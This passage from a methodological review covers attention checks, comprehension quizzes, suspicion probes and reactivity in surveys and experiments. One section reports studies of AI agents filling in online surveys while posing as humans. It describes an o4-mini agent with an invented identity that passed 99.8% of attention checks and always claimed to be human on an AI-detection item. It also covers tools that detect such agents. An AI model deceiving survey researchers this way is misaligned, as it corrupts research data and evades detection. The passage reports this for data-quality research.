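| Two news sites, contradictory wording | – | 48.8% |
| Two news sites, contradiction removed | – | 67.7% |
| "I am currently taking part in a survey" | 82.0% | 99.0% |
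| Counting the zeros in a table | 99.6% | 99.1% |
| Adding 2 and 3 | 97.8% | 100% |

Across the two Swedish items, the contradiction lowered the pass rate by 22 points. A second check later in the questionnaire showed the same drop. A researcher would have classed 31% of the panel as inattentive using the contradictory version of the "Strongly disagree" item, but only 6% using the other version.

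The German panel then asked people whether the previous page had contained a special request. Among those who had failed the "Strongly disagree" item, 31% said there had been no such request. Another 18% (about 6% of everyone who saw the item) said they had noticed the request and deliberately disobeyed it. The remaining 51% said they had followed the instruction, though they hadn't. Some of them probably misunderstood it, but others may have clicked carelessly, because "Yes, there was, and I followed the instruction" was the first option.

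*Do instructional manipulation checks measure inattention or miscomprehension* uses eye tracking rather than self-reports. All 21 participants passed a short IMC, and six failed a long one. Some of those six spent more time and effort on the long IMC than other participants did, so they probably misunderstood it. Others rushed. Six people are too few to estimate how common each problem is.

*Using Effective Attention Checks in Surveys*, by the polling firm Morning Consult, describes an extreme case. The firm's question told people to pick one item from a list, then told them to ignore that instruction and pick two specific items. More than half failed, but many of them had picked one of the two specified items, so they had evidently read at least part of the instructions.

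Very easy checks can miss most inattentive people. In the student sample, only 0.9% failed a question about how often they breathe oxygen. If 30% of a sample is inattentive and 1% fail the check, at least 29 in 30 inattentive people have passed. Such a check catches only people who are clicking blindly. Harder checks catch more people, but some of those who fail will have misread a tricky sentence or refused to cooperate. It makes sense to test a check first on people who are known to be reading, as Morning Consult recommends, and to rewrite it if many of them fail.

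Even well-written checks are weak predictors of attention in the rest of a survey. In the Swedish panel, 86% of people who passed the check at the start also passed the one near the end, compared with 74% of those who failed the first. With the two checks in the invented example, the figures would be 84% and 36%. The Swedish result partly reflects the mixture of easy and hard items, since people received their two checks at random and some, such as adding 2 and 3, were easy for nearly everyone. But most people who failed the first check passed the second, so a single failure is a poor reason to call someone careless.

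### Respondents that are not human

All of this assumes that a person is answering. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) used OpenAI's o4-mini model to build an AI agent that fills in online surveys. Westwood gave the agent an invented identity, with an age, education and home state, and a general prompt to answer as a human would. The agent then took 20 attention checks, mostly from the research literature, 300 times each. It made 10 errors in 6,000 attempts, a pass rate of 99.8%, and made no errors on 18 of the 20 checks.

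The agent also correctly answered a question about a vignette describing two programs to fight a disease, one that would lead to exactly 400 deaths and one that was a gamble, by identifying which had the more certain effect. Questions designed to expose AI were little better at detecting it. Some asked for things that few people can do, such as writing a program in the old computer language FORTRAN, and the agent declined 97.7% of the time. When instructed to type 17 if it was human and the first digits of pi if it was a language model, the agent always typed 17.

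Less capable models can pass attention checks too. In *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control* (2026), Panda, Chona and colleagues tested three small models that anyone can download, and all three passed them in every run. But an agent that can pass for a human won't necessarily do so. The agents tested in *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) often identified themselves as AI and refused to fill in surveys meant for people. Westwood's agent, by contrast, had instructions to imitate a human.

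Researchers disagree about how many AI agents actually take part in studies. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that completing a survey is much easier than keeping up a false identity on a panel that tracks its members' devices and behavior over time. Westwood tested only survey completion. One of these critics works for Prolific, a company that recruits participants for online studies, and another used to advise it.

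In *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, Gordon and colleagues (2026) looked for AI agents among 5,200 respondents from 10 platforms. They flagged 11–16% of respondents on Amazon's Mechanical Turk and at most 1% on every other platform. The flagged responses looked more like those of scripted bots than those of language models. Differences in quality between the platforms' human participants mattered several times more than agents did.

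Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that Prolific funded this study, employs two of its authors and made the detection tool. In a trial, the tool recognized all 125 surveys that AI had completed and wrongly flagged none of the 124 that humans had completed. With no errors in 124 surveys, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 2.4%, so the 1% flagged on most platforms could all be human. Missed agents are a more serious uncertainty, because the trial used five kinds of agent and others built to avoid detection might get past the tool. Westwood objects that outsiders can't test it.

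*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (2026) found much higher figures with different tests. On seven platforms, between 6% and 41% of participants failed, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. If online participants fail by mistake as often as people tested in person, and every agent fails, then between 4% and 40% of the online participants were agents. But people at home may be more careless or may be getting help from a chatbot, so the real share could be lower. Together, the two studies suggest that the share of agents is small on some platforms and very uncertain on others.

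A pass is weaker evidence of attention when more of the responses come from agents. Suppose that 1% of the researcher's 1,000 responses come from agents that pass 99.8% of the time, and that the humans are as attentive as before. About 90% of the responses that pass will still come from attentive people. If agents make up 10% of all responses, attentive people account for 79% of those that pass. The check also raises the agents' share from 10% to 14%, because it removes careless humans and almost no agents.

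Participants can also read the questions themselves but have a chatbot write the answers. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (2026) describes a pilot study on Prolific in which 45% of participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open-ended question. Some may have had innocent reasons, such as moving their own notes. *A Penny for Your Prompts* found copying and pasting a fairly reliable sign of chatbot use, but an ordinary attention check would not detect it.

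How much a passed attention check shows about an online participant therefore now depends on where the participant was recruited. On a panel that verifies its members and has few AI agents, a pass is moderate evidence that a person was reading at that moment. On a platform with many agents, it shows that the respondent, human or AI, could follow the instruction. A pass doesn't show that anyone read the treatment in either case.

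Survey Data Quality Lab's *Data Quality Hub*, a website that compares platforms, uses separate tests for whether participants are attentive, whether they are human and whether one person is answering through several accounts. For example, it looks at keystrokes to see whether a person is typing. In *The Collection of High-Quality Online Data*, Celebi, Exley and colleagues (2026) recommend recruiting widely for a first study, then inviting only the participants who gave high-quality responses to take part in the main study. This screens people before the experiment begins, but those who get through may differ from the wider population in more than their attention.

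## Checks that participants understood the task and believed the story

Someone can read every word of the instructions and still misunderstand the task or doubt that it is real. For example, a participant may read that money she puts into a shared fund will grow, and that the experimenter will then divide it equally among four players. She may repeat this rule correctly without working out that she would earn more by keeping her money. Or she may work that out but suspect that the other three players don't exist. Her contribution shows generosity only if she knows that it costs her money and believes that it helps other people.

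Recall, understanding and belief need different questions. In a game with a shared fund, a participant can show recall by saying how the experimenter will divide the fund, but to show understanding she has to say which choice would earn her the most. Finding out whether she believes the other players are real takes a separate question, called a suspicion probe. Economists have argued mostly about understanding, since many of their laboratories forbid deception, while psychologists, who often use deception, have argued mostly about belief.

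### Generosity and confusion in the public goods game

The shared fund comes from the public goods game, which economists use to study cooperation. In a common version, four players each receive 20 units of money and privately decide how many to contribute to a group project. They keep the rest, and every unit that anyone contributes pays 0.4 units to each of the four:

earnings = 20 − own contribution + 0.4 × everyone's contributions

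| Who contributes | Earnings of a player who contributes 20 | Earnings of a player who contributes nothing |
|---|---|---|
| All four players | 32 | – |
| Three players | 24 | 44 |
| One player | 8 | 28 |
| Nobody | – | 20 |

Each unit a player contributes returns 1.6 units to the group but only 0.4 to that player, so the player loses 0.6 whatever the others do. In a game played once, someone who cares only about money should contribute nothing.

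Most people contribute something. To study why, economists often use the "strategy method", in which players state in advance how much they would give for each average amount the others might give, from 0 to 20. Around 60% of players are "conditional cooperators", who give more when the others give more. Economists have usually taken this as a sign that people care about fairness.

Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2016) tested this interpretation in *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments* by having people play with computers, an idea that *Revisiting Kindness and Confusion in Public Goods Experiments* had used earlier. A computer gains nothing from a contribution, so a player who understands the game and wants to be fair to other people has no reason to give. Yet about half of the participants were conditional cooperators with computers too, according to the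 summary in *What Drives Conditional Cooperation in Public Good Games*. These conditional cooperators were more likely to misunderstand the game than participants who gave nothing, although everyone had answered the usual control questions. People who gave more to computers tended to give more to humans too.

This experiment and a similar earlier one each had at most 72 participants using the strategy method with computers, and both relied on other studies for the comparison with human partners. *The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference* (2022) reports a much larger test at the University of Lausanne, in which 845 people used the strategy method twice, once with human partners and once with computers. They read that each computer would contribute a random amount, and clicked a button labelled "I understand that I am in a group with the computer only."

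| | With people | With computers |
|---|---|---|
| Average contribution, out of 20 | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| Conditional cooperators | 76% | 69% |
| Contributed nothing in any case | 10% | 17% |

Only 7% of participants cooperated conditionally with people and gave computers nothing, as a concern for fairness predicts. Another 65% cooperated conditionally with both, and 9% gave nothing to either. For 64 participants, the experimenters pre-filled every answer with a zero, so giving nothing took no effort. Even so, 70% of them changed some of the zeros and paid to cooperate with computers.

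If people give to computers only because they are confused, and confusion adds just as much to what they give each other, social motives can explain only about 11% of the giving to humans. An economist who saw only the games with people might conclude that participants gave up a third of their money out of fairness.

That is probably too low, because confusion is not the only reason to give to a computer. Cooperating may be a habit that people don't switch off in a laboratory. Participants in the strategy method also give a separate answer for each level of contribution by the others, which may suggest to them that their answers ought to differ. And some may not have believed that their partners were computers, despite the button and the laboratory's ban on deception. *The Strategy Method* points out that people who distrust the instructions could equally doubt that their human partners are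 human. It similarly argues that people who wrongly apply a habit of cooperating to computers may also wrongly apply it to strangers in a one-off game. But a habit of cooperating with people is still a social motive, and subtracting the contributions to computers would remove it along with the confusion.

### What comprehension quizzes miss

Experimenters have long known that players might misunderstand this game, so they usually quiz them before it starts. In one question from the standard quiz by the economists Urs Fischbacher and Simon Gächter, the other three players contribute 30 units in total, and players must work out what they would earn by contributing 0, 8 or 15. The answers are 32, 27.2 and 23. Players can get these right by applying the formula, without noticing that their earnings fall as their contribution rises or considering whether this would hold if the others gave more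 or less.

In *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) made the quiz stricter by requiring correct answers before anyone could continue. They then asked how much a player should contribute to maximize their own benefit if the others had contributed 30 units. Only 2.5% of participants in one study and 4% in the other gave answers that showed they misunderstood. Participants contributed more to people than to computers, and the mix of conditional cooperators and other types also differed. Wang and colleagues concluded that social preferences are crucial when people play with each other, and that social norms may be the main reason people give to computers.

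Their second study also included a more general question from the 2016 experiment, which asked whether the contribution that earns a player the most depends on what the others contribute. It does not, but 74% of participants got this wrong after passing the quiz. Wang and colleagues did not consider the question directly relevant to misunderstanding the game. Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, disagree, arguing that someone who understands the game should answer both questions correctly. They suggest that some players wrongly think their own contribution can influence what the others give in the same round. Such a player could still see that giving nothing is best once the others have given 30, because their own contribution can no longer change that amount.

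The true rate of misunderstanding probably lies between these figures. The question about 30 units closely resembles one in the standard quiz, so participants could have answered it from memory. The general question is abstract and may confuse people who would make the right choice in any particular case. Strømland and colleagues also cite a study by Fosgaard, Hansen and Wengström in which about 40% of 2,042 participants wrongly answered a question like the one about 30 units, even though they too had passed several quiz questions.

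Misunderstanding the task does not necessarily change what participants contribute. Fosgaard and colleagues found that confused participants had a substantially different mix of behavior types. Wang and colleagues found no significant relationship between answers to the general question and behavior type, but they had only 72 participants. About 53 answered incorrectly and 19 correctly, so the share of conditional cooperators would have had to differ by roughly 37 percentage points between these groups for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference.

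Asking players whether they understood is even less informative than a quiz, because players who are wrong about which choice pays best usually don't know it. In *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation*, only 2.8% of participants reported that they had not fully understood the decision. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 40%, because it comes from different people playing a different version of the game.

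The best evidence against confusion as the main reason players contribute comes from an experiment in which researchers told a random group of players which choices would maximize their own income and which would maximize the group's. These players' contributions did not differ significantly from those of players who received no such explanation. If most giving were a mistake, the explanation should have reduced it substantially, unless many players ignored or misread it.

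Researchers also disagree about why contributions usually start fairly high and then decline in games that last several rounds. Cooperators may be giving up because others let them down, or confused players may be learning that contributing loses them money. *Confusion and Learning in the Voluntary Contributions Game* (2012) compared the usual game with a version that gave players very limited information. Simple learning could not reproduce the usual pattern of contributions, and confusion did not necessarily make people look more cooperative than they were. Burton-Chellew and West reached the opposite conclusion from 237 games in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*. Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022) agreed with them in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games*, which separated feedback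 about players' own earnings from feedback about other players' decisions. Players normally see both together.

In *Reply to Strømland et al.*, Wang and colleagues call on experimenters to minimize confusion instead of using it to explain cooperation. Both sides could accept that as advice for future experiments. In existing experiments, a contribution from someone who passed an arithmetic quiz is weak evidence of generosity, because many people who pass still don't know that giving always costs them money. The difference between what people give to humans and to computers is better evidence, and it is above zero in both large and small experiments.

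### Belief in Milgram's electric shocks

Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of 1961 and 1962 show why it matters whether participants believe an experiment's story. An experimenter told participants to give another person, the "learner", a stronger electric shock after each wrong answer in a memory test. The learner worked for Milgram, and the shocks and screams were fake. In the best-known version, about two-thirds of participants continued to the highest level, 450 volts. They almost certainly understood what the switches were supposed to do, but their obedience is alarming only if they believed the shocks were real.

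According to The American Scholar's *New Insight on a Famous Study*, Milgram mailed participants a questionnaire after the experiment, along with a report explaining the deception and why it was necessary. He asked how much they had believed that the learner was receiving painful shocks. His assistant Taketo Murata compared participants' answers with the shocks they had given, but Milgram never published the analysis. The historian Gina Perry found it in his archive.

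*Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments* (Perry, Brannigan and colleagues, 2020) reanalyzed these data. In 18 of the 23 variations of the experiment, participants who said they had fully believed the shocks were real stopped at a lower average level than the rest. If belief were unrelated to obedience, chance would produce a split at least this lopsided, in either direction, only about 1% of the time. *Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram's experiments cast doubt on his claims* (Dolan, 2019) reports that the data cover 656 questionnaires and that 56% of these participants refused to continue at some point. This refusal rate is higher than in the best-known version because many of the variations produced less obedience.

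Perry told Dolan that people who believed the learner was in pain were two and a half times more likely to defy the experimenter. The size of this difference depends on whether the ratio compares probabilities or odds. Gizmodo's *How Many People Really Went Through with the Milgram Experiment* gives Perry's estimate that about half of the participants believed. On that estimate, about 80% of believers and 32% of doubters defied the experimenter if the ratio compares probabilities. The figures are about 67% and 45% if it compares odds, as the results of many statistical models do.

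Laura Niemi, Edouard Machery and John Doris think these data do little to undermine Milgram. In Scientific American's *Milgram’s Infamous Shock Studies Still Hold Lessons for Confronting Authoritarianism*, they write that participants overwhelmingly said they had believed in the shocks, and that obedient and disobedient participants reported very similar levels of belief. The two sides may be counting believers differently. Milgram put the share of believers at 75%, according to Gizmodo, and the gap between this and Perry's half probably consists of people who had doubts but thought the shocks were likely real. Perry's comparison groups these people with the doubters.

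Niemi and colleagues also ask why participants would have been so visibly upset if they knew the shocks were fake. This is a good argument that most people didn't know this, but a weaker one against the possibility that many were unsure. Someone who thinks there is a one-in-three chance they are torturing a stranger has plenty of reason to be upset.

### Why the Milgram comparison is correlational

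Milgram did not randomly assign belief, so believers and doubters may have differed in other ways. For example, participants who trusted the experimenter may have been more inclined to obey him and also more confident that he would never let anyone get hurt. Their trust would then explain both their obedience and their doubts about the learner's pain. Obedience could also have produced doubt, because people who went on to 450 volts heard more of the performance than people who stopped early and so had more chances to notice something odd.

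Participants may also have changed their minds after the session. By the time they filled in the questionnaire, they knew the shocks were fake. Someone who had gone to 450 volts could feel better by remembering doubts, and someone who had refused had reason to remember believing the shocks were real, because that made the refusal look brave.

If a small number of obedient participants later reported doubts they didn't have at the time, that could create the whole difference in reported belief between the obedient and the defiant. Suppose 1,000 people take part, 560 defy the experimenter, and 70% of each group believe at the time that the shocks are real. Belief is then unrelated to obedience. If 30% of the obedient believers later say they had doubts, only 49% of the obedient will report having believed, compared with 70% of the defiant.

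| What they say later | Defied | Obeyed | Share who defied |
|---|---|---|---|
| They believed | 392 | 216 | 64% |
| They doubted | 168 | 224 | 43% |

This is nearly the gap that Perry's ratio implies if it is an odds ratio. The gap does not prove that people misremembered, but the questionnaire can't rule out that they did.

Interviews from just after the sessions rely less on memory. Matthew Hollander and Jason Turowetz listened to 91 of them, 46 with participants who had obeyed to the end. The Psychologist reports that the obedient participants' most common explanation for continuing, given by 72%, was that the learner hadn't really been harmed. Just under 60% said they had been following instructions. But participants gave these justifications after obeying. "Not really harmed" is also ambiguous, because someone can believe a shock is painful but does no damage.

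Later reinterpretation can't change how participants behaved during the sessions, but that behavior is harder to interpret. PsyPost's *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram’s obedience experiments* (2026) describes an analysis of how closely participants followed the memory test's procedure. Participants who quit had broken the rules less often before quitting than those who obeyed to the end. The most common violation among obedient participants was reading the next question aloud while the learner was screaming. They might have done this because they thought the screams were fake, or because they believed them and wanted to get the session over with.

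A randomized comparison like the one with computer partners would be more informative. Researchers could tell half of the participants that the learner was an actor. If these participants obeyed no more often than the others, doubt would be a poor explanation for obedience. If they obeyed much more often, belief would clearly affect obedience, but the experiment would still not show how many of Milgram's participants had believed him.

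### How often people admit suspicion

A suspicion probe at the end of an experiment is useful only if people answer it honestly. Researchers have tested whether they do by letting some participants learn about the deception beforehand. In one experiment, an actor posing as a fellow participant told 69 psychology students that the personality profile they were about to receive was fake. The experimenter then gave them the profile, which predicted that they would end up alone in life. Afterwards, the students sat alone at a computer and had at least five minutes to answer questions about the study. Only 36 of the 69 (52%) clearly revealed that they knew about or suspected the deception.

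This was a fairly good result. In an earlier experiment, the same researchers asked 624 students a shorter set of questions, and the students revealed much less. People are especially reluctant to say that somebody tipped them off, perhaps because they don't want to get that person into trouble. In a 1998 study by Sagarin, Rhoads and Cialdini, 1 of 81 participants admitted that an actor had given them the answer to the task. Newberry found in 1973 that between 30% and 80% of participants lied about such a tip, depending on how he asked.

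Dropping everyone who admits suspicion leaves many suspicious people in the sample. If 30% of participants know about a deception, half of them admit it, and nobody else reports suspicion by mistake, then about 18% of those who remain still know. If only 1 in 81 of those who know admits it, the share stays close to 30%.

Changing how researchers ask about suspicion helps somewhat. In the experiment with 624 students, those who answered on a computer revealed slightly more suspicion than those who spoke to the experimenter. Offering a reward for correctly stating the study's purpose also increased the number who showed awareness. But a reward encourages guessing, and someone who works out the purpose at the end may not have suspected anything earlier. When the reward was extra course credit, it also made students less willing to admit that someone had told them about the study.

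Asking participants about deception hints that there was some, so they may report suspicion that they did not feel during the experiment. This could explain why several studies have found that participants who report suspicion behave just like those who were fooled. *No evidence that post-experiment beliefs about deception cause participants to overreport suspicion* tested this explanation by changing what people believed about deception after the experiment, and found no support for it. The participants' suspicions may instead have been real but too vague to affect what they did. In both cases, a reported suspicion does not show that it influenced behavior, and the same is true when a language model says that it is being tested.

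Researchers seldom report using suspicion probes. Barrett, Neuberg and Luce reviewed published studies in *Suspicion About Suspicion Probes*, and the Association for Psychological Science reports that only 13% of the studies that deceived participants included a probe, compared with 12% of all studies. Yet in a survey of 77 social psychologists who use deception, all but two said that they normally ask about suspicion. Psychologists who ask may have been more likely to answer the survey, and some may ask without mentioning it in their papers. In either case, readers usually can't tell how many participants believed the story. This matters more if deception makes people generally distrustful. Hertwig and Ortmann, in *Deception in Experiments*, discuss the worry that deception leads participants to second-guess what experimenters want, which would affect honest experiments too.

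Laney, Bernstein and Loftus (2007) planted false memories of childhood experiences with food. Critics had argued that participants might simply be playing along, so the researchers gave them the usual cover story together with strong hints of another purpose, which was also false. Later the researchers admitted the deception and asked participants what the real purpose was. Participants could then share their suspicions without accusing anyone of lying, and anyone who named the hinted purpose had probably not guessed the true one.

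## How answering a check can change later behavior

The researcher with the article about a draft could ask people right after they read it how likely a draft is. But the question would make them think about their own chances of being called up just before they rate their support for the war, and they might give a different rating than if nobody had asked. A change in behavior caused by measuring or questioning people is called reactivity.

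Hauser and colleagues point out that experimenters see a check as a measurement, while participants experience it as another event in the study. At best, the check captures what people felt just before it, but the outcome depends on what they feel afterwards.

### Ways a question can affect the person answering

The best-known worry is that a check reveals the hypothesis. Someone who reads about a military draft, estimates how likely one is and then rates the war can guess that the researcher expects a connection. Some people will give the result the researcher seems to want, and others will resist giving it.

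A question can also lead people to name a vague feeling. Psychologists have reported that people who easily recall a few examples of their own assertiveness may judge themselves more assertive than people who struggle to recall many. According to Hauser and colleagues, Kühnen found in 2010 that this effect appeared only when participants had first rated how easy or difficult the recall was. Rating the difficulty may have turned a faint impression into something participants could reason from.

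This example is weaker than it used to be, because it is now in doubt whether ease of recall affects judgments. *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (Replication Index, 2021) argues that publication bias can fully explain 200 significant results supporting the effect, and that the only registered replication fits this conclusion. If the effect doesn't exist, Kühnen's pattern may have been a coincidence.

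Naming a feeling can also remove its effect. Keltner and colleagues found that making people feel sorrow lowered their satisfaction with life in general, but not if they had described their feelings first. They suggested that describing the sorrow led people to connect it with what had just happened in the experiment, so they no longer took it as a sign of how their lives were going. A manipulation check before the life satisfaction question would have shown that the treatment produced sorrow, but satisfaction would not have fallen. Researchers would normally count that result against their hypothesis, even though the check itself had hidden a real effect.

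Questions about feelings also turn people's attention to themselves. Kassam and Mendes (2013), in *The Effects of Measuring Emotion*, tested this with 112 people who had to count backwards from five-digit numbers in steps of 7 or 13. Some heard criticism over an intercom from an experimenter who sounded annoyed and incompetent, which was meant to make them angry. Others heard the same criticism in a warm voice, meant to make them ashamed. A third group worked alone without criticism. Before and after the counting, half the participants rated 14 emotions and their agreement with 10 statements, such as "I am losing my temper". The other half answered the same number of questions about technology, such as how often they used a webcam.

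Kassam and Mendes then measured how participants' hearts and blood vessels responded during a memory task. In the anger group, the amount of blood pumped per minute rose about five times as much in people who had answered questions about technology as in those who had rated their feelings. Blood vessels relaxed in the people asked about technology but tightened in those who had rated their feelings. The ratings made no detectable difference in the other two groups. Kassam and Mendes suspect that rating their feelings made angry people dwell on their anger, whereas ashamed people were already thinking about themselves.

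The six groups had only 15 to 19 people each after exclusions, so the finding needs a larger test. Answering 24 questions twice is also a much heavier intervention than a typical check. The ratings did not detectably change how angry participants looked on video or what they thought of the experimenter, and these outcomes are closer to what psychologists usually study. But Kassam and Mendes cite earlier research in which awareness of anger made people more aggressive and awareness of fear made them more reluctant to approach a snake. Some of that research used mirrors to make people more aware of themselves.

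Hauser and colleagues suggest that a check might also let people get rid of a feeling by expressing it. Someone who has just given an offensive person low ratings may feel less need to retaliate. But rating one's hostility could equally turn vague irritation into definite anger. Hauser and colleagues cite no experiment in which answering a check relieved a feeling. Their nearest evidence is indirect, since it concerns naming a stranger's emotion rather than expressing one's own. In brain imaging, people who named the emotion on a photographed face showed a weaker response in the amygdala, a region involved in emotion.

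Attention checks carry a different risk, because an IMC shows people that the researcher is willing to trick them. In *It's a Trap! Instructional Manipulation Checks Prompt Systematic Thinking on "Tricky" Tasks*, Hauser and Schwarz (2015) gave people an IMC either before or after the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of math problems with tempting wrong answers. In one problem, 5 machines take 5 minutes to make 5 widgets, and people have to work out how many minutes 100 machines would take to make 100 widgets. Many people answer 100, but the correct answer is 5. People who did the IMC first scored higher on the test. In a second study, an IMC also improved answers on a probability task.

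In Wadley (2015), *Online survey researchers should be cautious with trick questions*, Hauser explains that after a trick question, people think harder "to avoid potentially being tricked again". This helps a researcher who wants the most careful answers people can give, but one measuring how often people jump to conclusions would get too low a figure, even if she excluded no participants.

### Measuring reactivity with four groups

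To find out whether her check changes her result, the researcher can randomize the check as well as the article. Hauser and colleagues recommend this approach, which they adapt from the Solomon four-group design, a method for finding out whether a test given before a treatment alters the treatment's effect. One group reads the draft article and answers the check, a second reads the article without the check, and two more groups do the same with the other article. Everyone then rates their support for the war. Here are some invented averages:

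| | No check | Check before the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Other article | 50 | 50 |
| Draft article | 44 | 40 |
| Effect of the draft article | −6 | −10 |

The estimate of reactivity is the treatment effect with the check minus the treatment effect without it:

(40 − 50) − (44 − 50) = −4.

In this example, the check makes the article look more powerful than it is on its own. A check can also shift the averages for both articles by the same amount. The treatment effect would stay the same, but the researcher would be wrong about how many people support the war.

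This estimate is much less precise than the treatment effect itself. Suppose N people are split evenly among the four groups, and ratings within each group have a standard deviation of σ. To estimate the overall effect of the article, the researcher compares two halves of the sample. The standard error is

√(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N.

To estimate reactivity, she has to combine four averages, each from a quarter of the sample. Their errors add up:

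√(4 × σ²/(N/4)) = 4σ/√N.

So the standard error is twice as large for reactivity as for the overall effect. With 400 people and a standard deviation of 25 points, the two standard errors are 5 points and 2.5 points. If she found the reactivity of −4 in the table, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −14 to 6. She could not rule out that the check had no influence, or that it had more influence than the article.

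She would need four times as many people to estimate reactivity as precisely as the overall effect. She would need about 4,900 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a true reactivity of 4 points. With 400, she could reliably detect reactivity only if it were about 14 points or more. A finding of "no significant reactivity" from an experiment of ordinary size may therefore be very weak evidence that reactivity is absent.

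A researcher can leave the check out for half of the participants, or give it to that half after measuring the outcome. Both designs test whether answering the check first changes the outcome, but in the second, everyone answers the check. Hauser and colleagues found in their journal survey that few researchers use either design.

### The camera in the pen experiment

The best-known dispute over reactivity is about whether a camera changed participants' behavior. In 1988, Fritz Strack and two colleagues had people rate cartoons while holding a pen either between their teeth, which uses muscles involved in smiling, or between their lips, which makes smiling difficult. The teeth group found the cartoons funnier by 0.82 points on a 10-point scale, which suggested that facial expressions can affect feelings. When Wagenmakers, Beek and colleagues (2016), in *Registered Replication Report*, repeated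 the experiment in 17 laboratories, the difference was only 0.03 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.11 to 0.16.

The replication added a check in which experimenters pointed a video camera at each participant and explained that the recording would show whether they were holding the pen correctly. Strack objected that a camera makes people self-conscious, which may interfere with their feelings. He also complained that many participants were psychology students who could have known about the original study, and that the cartoons were dated.

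Noah, Schul and Mayo (2018), in *When Both the Original Study and Its Failed Replication Are Correct*, tested the objection about the camera with four groups. Half of the participants sat in front of a camera that they believed was recording them, and the others had no camera. These were the average ratings of the cartoons:

| | Pen between teeth | Pen between lips | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
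| No camera | 5.75 | 4.92 | 0.83 |
| Camera | 5.21 | 5.15 | 0.06 |

These averages closely match both the original result and the failed replication. The pen had a significant effect without the camera and no significant effect with it. But the camera's effect is the difference between the two pen effects, 0.77 points with a standard error of about 0.47. Its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.15 to 1.7, so the camera may have eliminated the pen's effect or done nothing.

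Noah and colleagues knew that their experiment was too small to reliably detect the influence of the camera. They calculated that they needed more than 120 people per group, but they recruited 50, and exclusions left 40 to 43. They chose 50 to test whether the pen has an effect without a camera, which they considered the more important question.

Eric-Jan Wagenmakers, who led the replication, and Quentin Gronau criticized Noah and colleagues' study in *Musings on Preregistration* on Bayesian Spectacles. Noah and colleagues had specified only one analysis in advance, the comparison between the two effects, and it was not significant by the usual two-sided test (p ≈ 0.10). They reported a one-sided p-value of 0.051. They replied that they had predicted the direction, and that the introduction to their plan had made clear they expected an effect only without the camera.

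The evidence is weak whichever test is used. Noah and colleagues calculated that their data were 2.16 times as likely if the camera mattered as if it didn't. For someone who started out undecided, that raises the probability that it mattered from 50% to 68%. Wagenmakers and Gronau said they would still bet against the effect of the pen, with or without a camera.

They also explained that an expert who reviewed the plan had strongly recommended the camera because people often hold the pen incorrectly. The laboratories excluded many participants based on the recordings. Without the camera, critics could have blamed a null result on badly held pens. Even in the experiment by Noah and colleagues, 20 of the 200 participants admitted not following the instructions.

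Hauser and colleagues conclude that a replication is no longer direct if it adds a check the original lacked. But leaving the check out makes a null result harder to interpret, as the commitment replication shows. A large replication can avoid this choice by randomly assigning which participants get the check. The 17 laboratories had roughly 100 participants each, and ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. If half of the participants had worked without a camera, the standard error for the camera's influence would have been about 0.15 points, and a difference of 0.77 would have been easy to detect.

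### Experiments that found little reactivity

Kane and Barabas repeated a series of published experiments and asked a factual manipulation check either just before or just after measuring the outcome. They found little evidence that asking the check first significantly distorted the treatment effects.

Hauser, Sunderrajan and colleagues (2016), in *Prior Exposure to Instructional Manipulation Checks does not Attenuate Survey Context Effects*, tested whether an IMC changes answers to ordinary survey questions as it had changed answers to math problems. They put one at the start or the end of two online surveys that reproduced known effects of question wording and order. In one survey, people said whether they favored a "Data Sharing Act" that did not exist. When the IMC came last, 46.5% favored the act after a question about Google giving users control of their data, and 9.1% favored it after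 a question about the government collecting private emails. Putting the IMC first did not significantly change this gap.

Nine such effects appeared when the IMC came last, and moving it to the start significantly changed only one, which concerned how important people said television was in their lives. With nine independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 37%, so this change may be a false alarm.

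The null results are weaker evidence than the reported detection rates suggest, though. Hauser, Sunderrajan and colleagues report that their surveys had a 98% and an 82% chance of detecting an effect of 0.3 standard deviations. Those figures apply to a comparison between people who did the IMC first and people who did it last. For most of the nine effects, however, they tested whether the IMC changed the difference between two versions of a survey question, which doubles the standard error. This lowers the chance of detecting a change of 0.3 standard deviations to about 54% in the first survey and 30% in the second.

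The largest body of evidence comes from mock vignettes, practice passages with factual questions that participants answer before the experiment. *Analyze the Attentive & Bypass Bias* describes four samples in which a random subset of participants did not get one. Across ten comparisons, seeing a mock vignette changed treatment effects by an average of 0.005 standard deviations. The reported standard error of this average, 0.01, is probably too small, because only about 2,800 people went without a mock vignette, and the treatment effect in a group of that size alone has a standard error of 0.03 to 0.04. Even so, the average change is unlikely to exceed about 0.1 standard deviations, and most of the treatment effects were around half a standard deviation.

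Mock vignettes raised the share of people who later answered a factual question about the experiment correctly by 5.8 percentage points in one sample and 2.3 points in another. This is compatible with the lack of any visible change in treatment effects. If the draft article lowers support by 10 points in people who read it, and a mock vignette gets another 6% of participants to read it, the average effect grows by only 0.6 points. *The Impact of Attentiveness Interventions on Survey Data* (2025) similarly found that measures such as a factual manipulation check had some effect on attention, but did not seem to change how much answers resembled each other merely because they came from the same survey.

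These studies make it reasonable to use a factual question or a practice passage in an experiment with short texts and opinion questions. None of them tested the effect of asking people to rate the state that the treatment is supposed to produce, which is the kind of check that Keltner's experiment gives the most reason to worry about. For such ratings, and for IMCs before reasoning problems, there is some direct evidence of reactivity and no comparable set of null results from large studies.

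### Asking after the outcome

The simplest precaution is to measure the outcome first. The check then can't affect the outcome, but the outcome can affect the check.

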